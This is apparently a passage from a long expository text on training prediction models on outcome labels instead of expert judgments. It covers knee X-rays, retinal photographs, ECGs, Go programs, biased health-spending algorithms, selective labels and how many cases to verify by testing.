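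Nobody knows what the network detects in the images. The 19 features that radiologists record account for 73 percent of the variation in its predictions, but adjusting for them did not weaken the link between the predictions and pain. Among patients who reported equal pain at the start, those with worse predictions were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

The network's predictions for individual patients are weak, though. Its R², the share of the variation in pain scores it accounts for, was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the grade. Pierson and colleagues reply that their aim was to explain a difference between groups, which doesn't require predicting each person's pain well. That is a reasonable defence of the finding about the gap, but a surgeon deciding how to treat one knee needs a more accurate prediction.

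The researchers estimated what would happen if surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade. With the number of knees counted as severely arthritic held constant, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11 to 22 percent. They call this analysis speculative. Also, a model that predicts pain does not necessarily predict who will feel better after an operation.

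### Pain that starts outside the knee

The main objection to using reported pain as a label is that it reflects more than the state of the knee. Stress, other illnesses and how a person copes all affect it. Poorer patients may have more stress, so a network trained on pain might learn to measure hardship.

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, answers this in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from the university's AI institute. Because the network used only X-rays, he argues, it could not have predicted pain whose cause lay elsewhere, and so "The pain is in the knee." (The article also lists race and income among the data the algorithm evaluated, but the network received only the images.)

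Outside causes that leave no trace in an X-ray can't help the prediction, as the argument says. They only add noise to the labels, and noise largely averages out. But some outside causes do leave a trace. Body weight is probably visible in a knee X-ray and also goes with pain. Pierson and colleagues checked this and found that the network predicted pain better than the grade within each of four weight bands. After they adjusted for weight, age, past injuries, smoking and several other factors together, the 0.94 points fell to 0.77, so most of the signal remains. But pain could also affect the image, for example if people with a sore knee stand differently for the X-ray. The network also leaves 57 percent of the racial gap unexplained, so Leskovec's conclusion is too strong for the pain as a whole.

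Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) made a more careful version of the argument in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*. They trained networks on about 53,000 X-rays of single knees from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative and obtained an R² of 0.14 for pain. They treat this as a lower bound on how much of the variation in pain knee structure can explain. Better images should raise the bound, and whatever the best possible scan left unexplained would be due to outside causes or to errors in measuring pain.

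Those measurement errors are large. Hill and colleagues note that for people of this age, a change of less than about 20 points on the pain scale may be noise. By the usual formula, noise of that size would make up about a fifth of the variation in scores, so it cannot explain most of what the networks fail to predict.

The results also show that the network predicts pain only modestly well. Of 3,668 knees with a grade of 0, meaning no visible arthritis, 710 were painful, and the network identified 404 of these. But over the whole test set, at a similar threshold, it raised a false alarm for 39 percent of the knees with little or no pain. For severe pain, it found only 4 of 472 such knees, and answering "no" every time would have matched its reported accuracy of 96 percent.

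This is a useful replication of the basic finding, but it used the same patients and did not examine race. Research on knee X-rays depends heavily on this one group. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies that predict how the disease develops, reports that 97 percent trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27 percent tested them on outside data. Pierson and colleagues asked for an independent test of the racial finding, which still seems to be missing.

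The data for a replication may now exist. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes half a million X-rays from 83,011 patients at four hospitals, along with pain scores from routine care. Forty percent of the patients were Black. Average reported knee pain was 4.7 out of 10 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients. The comparison would be harder than in the original study. Hospital staff often recorded the site of the pain only as "lower extremity", and everyone in the data had received a knee X-ray, in most cases because a doctor had ordered it. The arthritis grades come from another AI model, which matched human graders on 76 percent of knees in an earlier test, so a researcher would be comparing a network trained on pain with a network trained to imitate radiologists.

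### Swelling that a flat photograph seems to hide

Training on a direct measurement avoids many of the problems of training on pain. Diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell, which threatens sight. A three-dimensional scan called optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures the swelling, and doctors use the result to decide on treatment. But scanning every diabetic patient each year would cost too much, so screening programmes take a flat photograph of the retina instead. Graders check the photograph for fatty deposits near the centre, the same deposits that Krause and colleagues' specialists had counted by different rules.

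The deposits are a poor proxy for swelling. In earlier studies, only 42 percent of patients with deposits had swelling on the scan, and a third of swollen eyes lacked features such as deposits.

Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, trained a network with only the cheap photograph as input and took the label from the scan. They collected 6,039 photographs from a retina clinic in Bangkok and labelled an eye as swollen if its scan showed that the retina was at least 250 micrometres thick at the centre. On 1,033 photographs of other patients from the same clinic, three retina specialists found 82 to 85 percent of the swollen eyes but raised false alarms for at least half of the eyes without swelling. At the same detection rate, the network raised false alarms for 20 percent of the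 eyes without swelling. At the specialists' false-alarm rate, it found 96 percent of the swollen eyes.

The photograph therefore contained information about thickness that the specialists were not using. To locate it, the researchers trained more networks on small circular sections of each photograph. Networks did nearly as well with a section that extended one disc diameter from the centre of the retina as with the full image (the disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The network's errors were also milder than the specialists'. Of the swollen eyes it missed, 35 percent were within 25 micrometres of the cut-off, compared with 17 percent of those the specialists missed.

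On 990 photographs from the United States, taken with different equipment, the network and human graders both found fewer of the swollen eyes, 57 and 55 percent respectively. The network's false alarm rate was still less than half the graders', 9 percent compared with 21. The rule about deposits put these graders and the Thai study's specialists at a disadvantage, because it predates the current treatment and was not designed to detect this kind of swelling. This makes the comparison between people and machine less fair, but it also shows the benefit of changing the label, because a network trained on the specialists' grades would have learned the outdated rule.

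### Electrocardiograms with labels from the artery

The angiogram is the better instrument for detecting blocked heart arteries. In tests by several groups, AI models built to detect blockages from an ECG found more of them than the standard ST-elevation criteria did.

| Patients | Found by standard criteria | Found by AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments | 23% | 52% |
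| International evaluation | about 33% | about 81% |
| Patients already sent to the catheter laboratory | 68% | 89% |

The Swedish figures come from Lindow and colleagues, the international ones from a review, *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, and the last row from *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*. The rates differ so much mainly because the studies covered different kinds of patients. Doctors had already judged everyone in the last row to be an emergency, so we can't learn from that study about blockages they overlooked. It does show that the model can correct false alarms, because the model correctly classified 86 of the 118 patients who turned out not to need the laboratory.

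Part of the gain is available without AI. Lindow and colleagues also applied an extended set of criteria that includes subtler signs specialists already know, and it detected 41 percent of the blockages. But it produced many more false alarms. Only 14 percent of the patients it flagged had a blocked artery, compared with 51 percent of those the AI flagged. More than half of the AI's false alarms were patients with another kind of heart attack.

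Doctors' readings are a harder comparison than fixed criteria. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes a model by Al-Zaiti and colleagues whose reference diagnoses were checked against angiograms. On patients held back from the original group, the model's AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for clinicians. At two other sites, the model had a smaller advantage, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.80 for clinicians.

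The largest of these projects is a Swedish study, *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* (Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which used 540,372 ECGs from emergency departments. For 1,583 of these ECGs, the cardiologist performing the patient's angiogram had identified a fresh blockage, and for another 4,279, a different kind of heart attack. The remaining 99 percent came from controls without a recorded heart attack. Few of the controls can have had an angiogram, since only about one in ten of Lindow and colleagues' chest-pain patients had one, and some may have had blockages that were missed.

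The model had an AUC of at least 0.95 for blockages in Swedish patients it had not seen, and 0.83 at a hospital in São Paulo. In the São Paulo patients, the AUC was 0.96 for blockages with ST elevation and 0.82 for those without. The model thus works on blockages that doctors tend to miss, but considerably less well than on those they already recognise.

Gustafsson and colleagues' model identified STEMIs in another Brazilian data set, labelled with doctors' readings, better than a model trained on that data set. They draw the broader conclusion that a model trained on human labels can at most match the best humans, while one trained on outcomes can surpass them. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the two models learned from different patients as well as different kinds of label, and the test measured agreement with doctors. The Swedish STEMI label was also partly a judgment,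 since it was a diagnosis made at discharge. And models can outperform the people they imitate, as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists, although not where those people share an error.

None of these studies shows that patients do better when hospitals use such a model. Gustafsson and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone deploys their model, partly because doctors can't easily check an alarm based on signs they don't recognise.

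### Expert moves and game results in Go

A cleaner comparison would keep the model the same and change only the kind of label it learns from. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came close to this in 2017 with Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Go is unusually well suited to outcome labels because the rules determine who has won, every finished game has a result, and the board shows everything that matters.

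DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves and learned from millions of games against itself. One part of its network learned to forecast the winner, with the game's result as the label. Another part learned to suggest moves, with labels from a search that looked ahead and used the forecasts to evaluate the positions each move could lead to. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

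The two programs differed in design, so that match alone doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on expert games. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A developer who scored the two by agreement with experts would have chosen the weaker player, as in the example of the thousand patients. The comparison is still imperfect because playing against itself gave AlphaGo Zero new positions as well as new labels.

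Professional Go players turned out to have shared some errors. For example, they had long taught that invading a corner early at the "3-3 point" was a mistake because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. Later versions of AlphaGo played the move regularly, and many professionals have since adopted it.

However, programs that learn from results also make systematic errors. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that had also learned by playing against itself. Human amateurs could easily defeat the opponent, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which was playing at a strength well above that of the best humans. The opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save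 the stones. A strong amateur learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

The results that KataGo learned from were all correct, but they came only from positions that its own style of play produced, and it probably met too few of these rings to learn how to judge them. The trick also worked, though less often, against Go programs that other teams had trained through self-play. Adding such positions to the training data helped against the original attack, but when researchers tested this and two other defences in 2024, newly trained opponents beat all three.

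## How outcome records take on experts' errors

Hospital and court records depend on experts' decisions, just as KataGo's training data depended on its own play. Doctors decide what care a patient receives, and so what it costs. They also decide who gets a test and who gets a treatment that might prevent the outcome. A mistake in any of these decisions can enter the outcome labels, and a model trained on those labels can learn the mistake even if the data contain no expert opinions.

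### Health spending as a measure of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Many use commercial software to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the hospital's programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

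The algorithm predicted the cost of care, which developers used as a proxy for need. Sicker people generally cost more, but cost also depends on whether they get to see a doctor and what the doctor orders. Over the whole sample, Black patients cost slightly more than white patients ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540) but were considerably sicker (1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2). That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that health systems spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients. This can only be true of patients in similar health, since the raw average was higher for Black patients.

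A model that predicted cost perfectly would still tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient, and that ranking would score as correct in a test against recorded costs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A count of chronic conditions is itself a record of doctors' diagnoses. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients and more emergency visits, so doctors may have had fewer chances to diagnose them. If so, the count understates their illness, and the true gap is wider than 26.3 percent. The researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs, which don't depend on a diagnosis, and found more signs of uncontrolled illness in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

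According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked at the time, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a better outcome label, which combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions and reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. They could do this only because the hospital had recorded health separately from spending.

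### What untested patients leave unknown

Accurate outcome records can still mislead if they cover only some of the cases. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use the term **selective labels** for outcomes recorded only for the cases on which an expert chose to act. In their example, if a judge denies bail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

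Suppose the hospital with a thousand patients has a perfect test, but doctors order it only for patients they already consider ill. Of the 200 atypical patients, 120, or 60 percent, are ill. Doctors suspect and test 24 of them, all of whom test positive, and leave the other 176 untested. If an analyst counts the untested patients as healthy, the estimated illness rate is 24 of 200, or 12 percent, which repeats the doctors' judgment. Dropping the untested patients instead gives an estimate of 24 of 24, or 100 percent.

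A model trained the first way classifies every atypical patient as healthy, and one trained the second way classifies them all as ill. The second decision is better in this hospital, but the model would make it even if the other 96 patients were healthy and only 12 percent of the group were ill.

The data support only a range of answers. For patients with a given record, let t be the share whom doctors test, r the share of those who are ill, and u the unknown share of untested patients who are ill. The share of all of them who are ill is

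p = tr + (1 − t)u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1,

tr ≤ p ≤ tr + (1 − t)

For the atypical patients, t is 0.12 and r is 1, so p is between 12 and 100 percent. Every value in that range fits the records equally well. The range is as wide as the untested share, here 88 percentage points, however many patients the hospital adds.

A range can still settle some decisions. A doctor who treats anyone with at least a 10 percent risk should treat all the atypical patients, because the range starts at 12 percent. If the cut-off were 50 percent, the range would not settle the decision.

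Assumptions can narrow the range of possible illness rates. Suppose doctors tend to test the riskier patients, so that the illness rate among the untested, u, is at most the rate among the tested, r. Doctors test 10 percent of the healthy ordinary patients and find no illness, so the assumption reduces the range for that group from 0–90 percent to zero. It doesn't narrow the range for the atypical patients, because all of those tested were ill.

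A stronger assumption is that, among patients with the same record, the tested and the untested are ill equally often. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this assumption gives exact values for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness, provided that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. For cases where the decision-maker sees things the records omit, the paper drops the assumption and derives ranges instead. In the hospital, the doctors chose whom to test by an unrecorded cue, so the assumption gives a wrong answer of 100 percent.

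An analyst can also work out which missing outcomes are most worth collecting. *Hidden Tails* (2026) does this when the goal is to estimate the average loss among the worst cases, which often matters more than the average over everyone. It ranks missing outcomes by how much each would narrow the range of possible values for this loss per dollar spent.

The problem can get worse once a model is in use. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose predictions determine whose outcomes get recorded. If the hospital tests only the patients its model flags, a model that has learned the 12 percent figure will leave the atypical patients untested, and new data will never contradict that figure.

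### Strict and lenient judges

Experts who act on different numbers of cases can supply some of the missing outcomes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used such differences to study bail in New York City. Cases there are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 fail to return. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, and researchers imagine jailing the 10 it ranks riskiest. If 7 of those 10 were among the 18 who failed to return, jailing all 10 leaves 80 released defendants and 11 failures. That is as many releases as the strict judge made, with three fewer failures. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes, so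 researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges made serious mistakes, releasing nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime (which here includes failing to return to court) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Violent crime fell in the simulation too, which matters because judges may have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violence in particular.

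The same idea narrows the range for the atypical patients if one doctor is more cautious than the rest. Suppose this doctor sees a random share of the atypical patients, tests 80 percent of that share and finds that 70 percent of those tested are ill. The formula then puts the illness rate between 56 and 76 percent, so most atypical patients are ill. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers*, a 2025 conference paper, develops training methods that use this kind of variation between decision-makers.

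The method is weakest where experts share an error. Even the lenient judge jails 10 of the 100 defendants, and if every judge wrongly jails the same kind of harmless person, comparing the judges can't reveal the mistake. In the hospital, all five experts overlook the same 96 patients, so comparing the experts can't reveal that those patients were missed.

### Heart-attack tests that doctors did not order

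Some outcomes enter the records whether or not a doctor orders a test. A patient sent home with an undetected heart attack may return with a worse one or die. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used such events to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack.

The researchers trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where it disagreed with the doctor. A disagreement doesn't prove the doctor wrong, because the doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the records. The researchers therefore checked whether tested patients benefited from the test and whether untested patients later came to harm. Doctors tested many patients whom the algorithm rated low-risk, and these patients did not benefit. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of these patients later suffered serious events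 or died.

A harmful event after a skipped test still doesn't prove a mistake, since the patient might have been too frail to treat. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used a natural experiment. Staff on some emergency-room shifts order more tests than staff on others, and patients arrive on one shift or another largely by chance. Comparing shifts confirmed the earlier findings. The comparison assumes that shifts differ only in how much testing is done, but staff who test more may also be more careful in other ways.

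Financial incentives would push doctors in one direction, so they don't easily explain why doctors test both too much and too little. The researchers instead propose that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, though they call this part of their evidence suggestive. The study could detect errors common to many doctors because it used an outcome that did not depend on what the doctors suspected. But later harm is a less precise label than a test result, because some missed heart attacks lead to no recorded harm and some deaths have other causes.

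### Models that rank untested patients backwards

Training only on tested patients can make a model's predictions too high. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that it can also reverse them when the disease has a form that the model's inputs can't reveal and doctors use other information to decide whom to test.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have a form of heart disease that leaves no trace on the ECG. Doctors test 90 percent of patients with a clearly abnormal ECG. If the ECG looks normal, they rely on other signs, such as worrying symptoms or a blood test. Among these patients with normal ECGs, they test 82 percent of those with the invisible disease and 14 percent of the others. Among patients without the invisible disease, a visible form affects 35 percent of those with an abnormal ECG and 5 percent of those with a normal one.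 The testing rates and the rates of visible disease come from Schubert and colleagues' simulation.

| Share who are ill | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 43% | 42% |
| Untested patients | 7% | 42% |

Tested patients with normal ECGs usually had some other alarming sign that prompted the test, so their risk is slightly higher than that of tested patients with abnormal ECGs. A model that learned these figures perfectly would give untested patients with normal ECGs about six times their true risk and rank them above those with abnormal ECGs. In the simulation, this reversal appeared once the invisible form made up about 35 to 40 percent of all cases, and here it makes up 36 percent.

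Schubert and colleagues looked for the same effect in emergency-department records from an urban academic hospital in the United States. They trained three large ECG models to predict who would receive a stent or bypass, using only patients who had undergone catheterization. They also trained models for particular diagnoses on ECGs from 13,589 patients who had angiograms at a hospital in Chongqing, China. They evaluated every model on the American patients by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For untested patients, the outcome was a major cardiac event or death within 30 days.

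| What the model learned to predict | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterized patients | AUC for serious events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Blocked artery | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Unstable angina | 0.49 | 0.31 |

A developer who compared the models on catheterized patients would choose the angina model, which ranks untested patients worse than chance. Among the untested patients it rated in the safest tenth, 34.3 percent had serious events, compared with 5.7 percent in the riskiest tenth. The model trained on blocked arteries works much better for untested patients because a blockage often shows on the ECG. Unstable angina, in which the heart gets too little blood but its muscle survives, often leaves the ECG normal.

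Patients' frailty may also explain part of this. Doctors avoid invasive procedures on very frail patients, who often die of other causes. A model that predicts stents may therefore have learned to recognise patients fit for a procedure, who would have fewer serious events anyway. The outcome includes deaths unrelated to a missed heart attack, so it can't separate the two explanations. Obermeyer is also a co-author of the studies of spending, heart-attack testing and knee pain, so replication by an independent group would be especially useful.

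The suggested remedy is to choose a target that the inputs can reveal, and to evaluate the model on untested patients too. The usual statistical correction gives more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In the simulation, this correction did not prevent the reversal when the weights depended only on the ECG, but it did when they also depended on the other signs the doctors had used. A hospital that wants to make this correction therefore has to record those signs.

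Schubert and colleagues also cite work by Chang and colleagues on hospitals that test some groups of patients less than others. In 2024 Chang and Wiens proposed a remedy for this based on expectation-maximization, the alternating procedure behind the Dawid-Skene model. It fills in each missing label with the model's current estimate, retrains the model and repeats. The full method also takes account of who gets tested, which can correct for differences between groups if the records explain those differences. The filling-in adds no information of its own. Starting from 12 percent for the atypical patients, the next estimate is

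(24 + 176 × 0.12) / 200 = 23 percent

Repeating the step raises the estimate until it reaches 100 percent, the rate among tested patients.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

Even if every patient's outcome is recorded, those outcomes may depend on how doctors treated the patients. Suppose 40 percent of patients with severe chest pain would die without treatment, but doctors treat them all and only 10 percent die. Suppose also that 25 percent of patients with subtler symptoms would die without treatment, and doctors treat none of them. A model trained on deaths would then rate the second group's risk as two and a half times the first's. This correctly reveals that doctors are overlooking the danger to the second group. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would withhold treatment from the patients with severe chest pain, who need it most.

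In other cases, treatment decisions hide the doctors' errors. Many patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors may withdraw life support if they think recovery is unlikely. The patient then dies, as the doctors predicted. If the profession is too pessimistic about one kind of patient, the records will still appear to confirm its judgment.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients from one medical centre. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows what would have happened with continued treatment, because doctors limited it or another fatal problem intervened. Of the other 1,068 patients, 726 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive. By the earlier formula, between 29 and 86 percent of all 2,497 patients would have recovered with continued treatment.

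To fill the gap, the researchers used experts' estimates. Three to five experts reviewed each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues then trained neural networks, varying how much weight these estimates received. The networks that used the estimates also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

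| Weight on experts' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three networks rank patients with known outcomes about equally well, so a developer who checked only the AUC would miss the large differences in the networks' predicted probabilities. The two networks that used the experts' estimates have worse Brier scores than a rule that gives every patient a 68 percent chance of recovery, which would score 0.218.

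The last column measures agreement with experts, which may differ from accuracy because, as Shen and colleagues stress, the estimates record what experts believe. The reviewers belong to the same profession as the doctors who limited treatment, so if that profession underestimates patients' chances, the networks that agree most with the reviewers will too. But the first network was trained only on patients whom doctors continued to treat, who probably had better chances, so it may overestimate the chances of the rest. Since decisions to withdraw treatment vary between doctors and hospitals, a comparison like the one between judges might help, but only for patients whom at least some doctors continue to treat.

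### Correcting for measurement error and treatment together

A wrong proxy and an effective treatment can distort the same record. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined health spending as a proxy for need and found that the proxy's error rates depend on whether the patient is in the care programme.

| | False alarms (high cost without need) | Misses (need without high cost) |
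|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

An enrolled patient without high needs is therefore slightly more likely to have high costs (64 percent) than an unenrolled patient with high needs (61 percent). Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer supervision leads to more spending. Selection may also contribute, since the programme chose people partly for their high expected costs.

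Their correction uses the earlier formula s = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a, where s is now the share of patients with a positive outcome label, and the miss rate m and false-alarm rate a can differ between treated and untreated patients. Solving for the true share p gives

p = (s − a) / (1 − m − a)

To predict what would happen without treatment, the method trains only on untreated patients. It weights each patient by the inverse of the probability that someone with their record goes untreated, so that the weighted group resembles all patients. It also adjusts the training loss for the two error rates, so that on average it equals the loss on true outcomes.

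The error rates can be estimated from patients whose true status is certain. Among patients who certainly don't have the disease, the share recorded as ill is the false-alarm rate. Among those who certainly have it, the share recorded as healthy is the miss rate. Knowing how common the disease is overall can replace either group.

In a simulation with 60,000 cases, a model trained on true outcomes was right about 77 percent of the time, and a model that ignored both problems was right 47 to 56 percent of the time. The joint correction was right 73 to 75 percent of the time when the researchers supplied the true error rates, but only 65 to 69 percent when it had to estimate them. With estimated rates, it did worse than a model that corrected only for treatment in two of the five settings.

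The method also requires that the records explain who gets treated, that every kind of patient has some chance of each decision, and that the error rates are the same for all patients who receive the same decision. A blind spot violates the last condition. Suppose the hospital uses discharge diagnoses as outcome labels, and they simply repeat the experts' opinions. Ordinary patients whose true condition is certain would show a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent each. Applied to the atypical patients, of whom 12 percent have a diagnosis of illness, the formula gives

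(0.12 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 2.5 percent

The correction has moved the estimate further from the true 60 percent. Guerdan and colleagues say their method can be combined with others that let error rates vary between patients, but someone would still have to know the error rate in the blind spot.

### Learning from experts where they agree

Experts' judgments may still contain useful information when outcomes are unreliable or missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where they are consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), presented the idea as a remedy for selective labels. If experts always make the decision that leaves the outcome unrecorded for certain kinds of cases, reweighting recorded outcomes cannot help, but the experts' agreement may still provide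 information about those cases.

The method works even if only one expert has seen each case:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, and select the cases where it is nearly certain, for example at least 95 percent.
2. Estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted for slightly more, and drop the cases that depend on only one or a few experts.
3. For the remaining cases, use the experts' decision as the training label. For all others, use the recorded outcome.

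The second step is needed because experts often see different kinds of cases. If one doctor handles nearly all night-time emergencies, a confident prediction about those cases may reflect only that doctor's habits.

De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the combination predicted better than either source alone in clinical simulations and in data from a child-abuse hotline. The recorded outcome in the hotline data was removal from the home, which did not reflect the risk to some children whom call workers considered at risk. The combination was significantly more precise for these children.

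The method does badly when the experts agree because they share an error. Suppose the hospital has given every patient the cheap blood test from the previous section. A model trained on the results alone classifies the atypical patients as ill and is 92.0 percent accurate. Suppose the hospital also adopts the experts' decisions wherever at least 85 percent of the experts agree. The experts call 88 percent of atypical patients healthy, so their decisions replace the test results for that group, and accuracy falls to 88.0 percent.

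A stricter threshold can make the problem worse. If the experts missed all 120 ill atypical patients, they would agree completely about that group but only 90 percent of the time about each kind of ordinary patient. At a threshold of 95 percent, the method would follow the experts only for the group they misjudge and use the test results for everyone else.

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the observed data alone can't rule out this risk. They suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions fall unequally on different demographic groups, though they don't consider the result conclusive. The check could flag a profession that overlooks illness in women, for instance, but it would miss blocked arteries without ST elevation if they were equally common in every group.

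When doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the recorded outcomes are compatible with any illness rate from 0 to 100 percent, and following the doctors' judgment may be the most sensible choice. For example, they are surely right not to order angiograms for healthy children with bruised ribs. But doctors who share a blind spot also agree not to test, so the records lack the outcomes that would reveal their error. To tell the two situations apart, a hospital could follow up the patients whom doctors agree to send home and count later heart attacks and deaths, or test a small random sample of them.

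## Correcting many expert labels with a few verified cases

The hospital with a thousand patients can find out whether its doctors were right by testing some of the people they agreed to send home. But tests cost money and some carry risks, so it matters how many tests the hospital needs and which patients it picks.

### How many patients to test

Doctors have tested 24 of the 200 atypical patients, and all 24 were ill. Suppose the hospital now draws 50 of the other 176 at random and gives them the same perfect test. Since 96 of the 176 are ill, it should find about 27 ill patients among the 50. If the rest are ill equally often, the illness rate in the whole group is

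(24 + 176 × 27/50) / 200 = 60 percent

The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is about 6 percentage points. The hospital can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is between 48 and 72 percent, whereas its records alone were consistent with any rate from 12 to 100 percent. About 97 percent of possible samples would give an estimate above one half and so lead to the right decision for the group.

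Showing that the experts are wrong takes far fewer tests than measuring how wrong they are. If they were right, all 176 patients would be healthy, so one ill patient is enough to refute them. Testing five patients at random would find at least one ill patient 98 percent of the time. Measuring how wrong the experts are takes more tests because halving the standard error requires four times as many.

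In practice the hospital wouldn't know to focus on the atypical patients, but it could test a sample of the 530 patients whom all five experts called healthy. Fifty tests would find about nine ill patients, where the Dawid-Skene model predicts none. All nine would have the same kind of record, so the hospital would know which kind of patient to test next.

Finding rarer errors requires larger samples. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, the hospital must test about 30 patients if the experts are wrong about 10 percent of them, 300 if they are wrong about 1 percent, and 3,000 if they are wrong about 0.1 percent. If 300 random tests found no expert errors, the hospital could be 95 percent confident that the experts are wrong about less than 1 percent of such patients.

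### Why chance should pick the patients

The 60 percent estimate assumes that the untested patients resemble the tested ones, and random selection justifies this assumption. If doctors picked the 50 patients who looked sickest and 40 turned out to be ill, the same calculation would give 82 percent.

Checking only the 328 patients the experts disagree about would save effort but reveal nothing about the 96. Using a model's uncertainty to choose whom to check works better here, because a model trained on the majority vote makes less certain predictions for atypical patients than for the others. But if the experts had missed all 120 ill patients, the model's predictions would have been most certain for the atypical group, and the hospital would have checked that group last.

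The hospital can give some patients a higher chance of being tested than others, as long as it knows each patient's chance and none is zero. Suppose it tests half of the disputed patients and one in ten of the others. It then counts each tested patient as two if disputed and as ten otherwise. Of the 530 patients whom all the experts called healthy, it tests 53, finds nine or ten ill and counts them as about 96. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses this weighting to concentrate tests on cases where a model is uncertain.

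Such estimates are right on average whatever each case's chance of selection, but they can be very noisy. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that the variance becomes large when cases with big errors have a small chance of selection, as happens in a blind spot. Suppose the hospital can run 100 tests and wants to know how many of its thousand patients are ill. If it picks all 100 patients at random and uses their results to correct the majority vote, the standard error is about 29 patients. If it uses 90 tests on the disputed patients and 10 on the other 672, the standard error is about 74.

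Li and colleagues propose mixing random selection with selection by uncertainty, in proportions set by how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors. With enough data, the mixture is never less precise than either method alone. They tested it on a survey about approval of a presidential candidate, using a poorly trained model to predict the answers. Selection by uncertainty did worse than random selection, and the mixture did better than both. But setting the proportions well requires an estimate of the model's errors, and a hospital that has never tested undisputed cases has no such estimate for those cases.

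### Correcting an average

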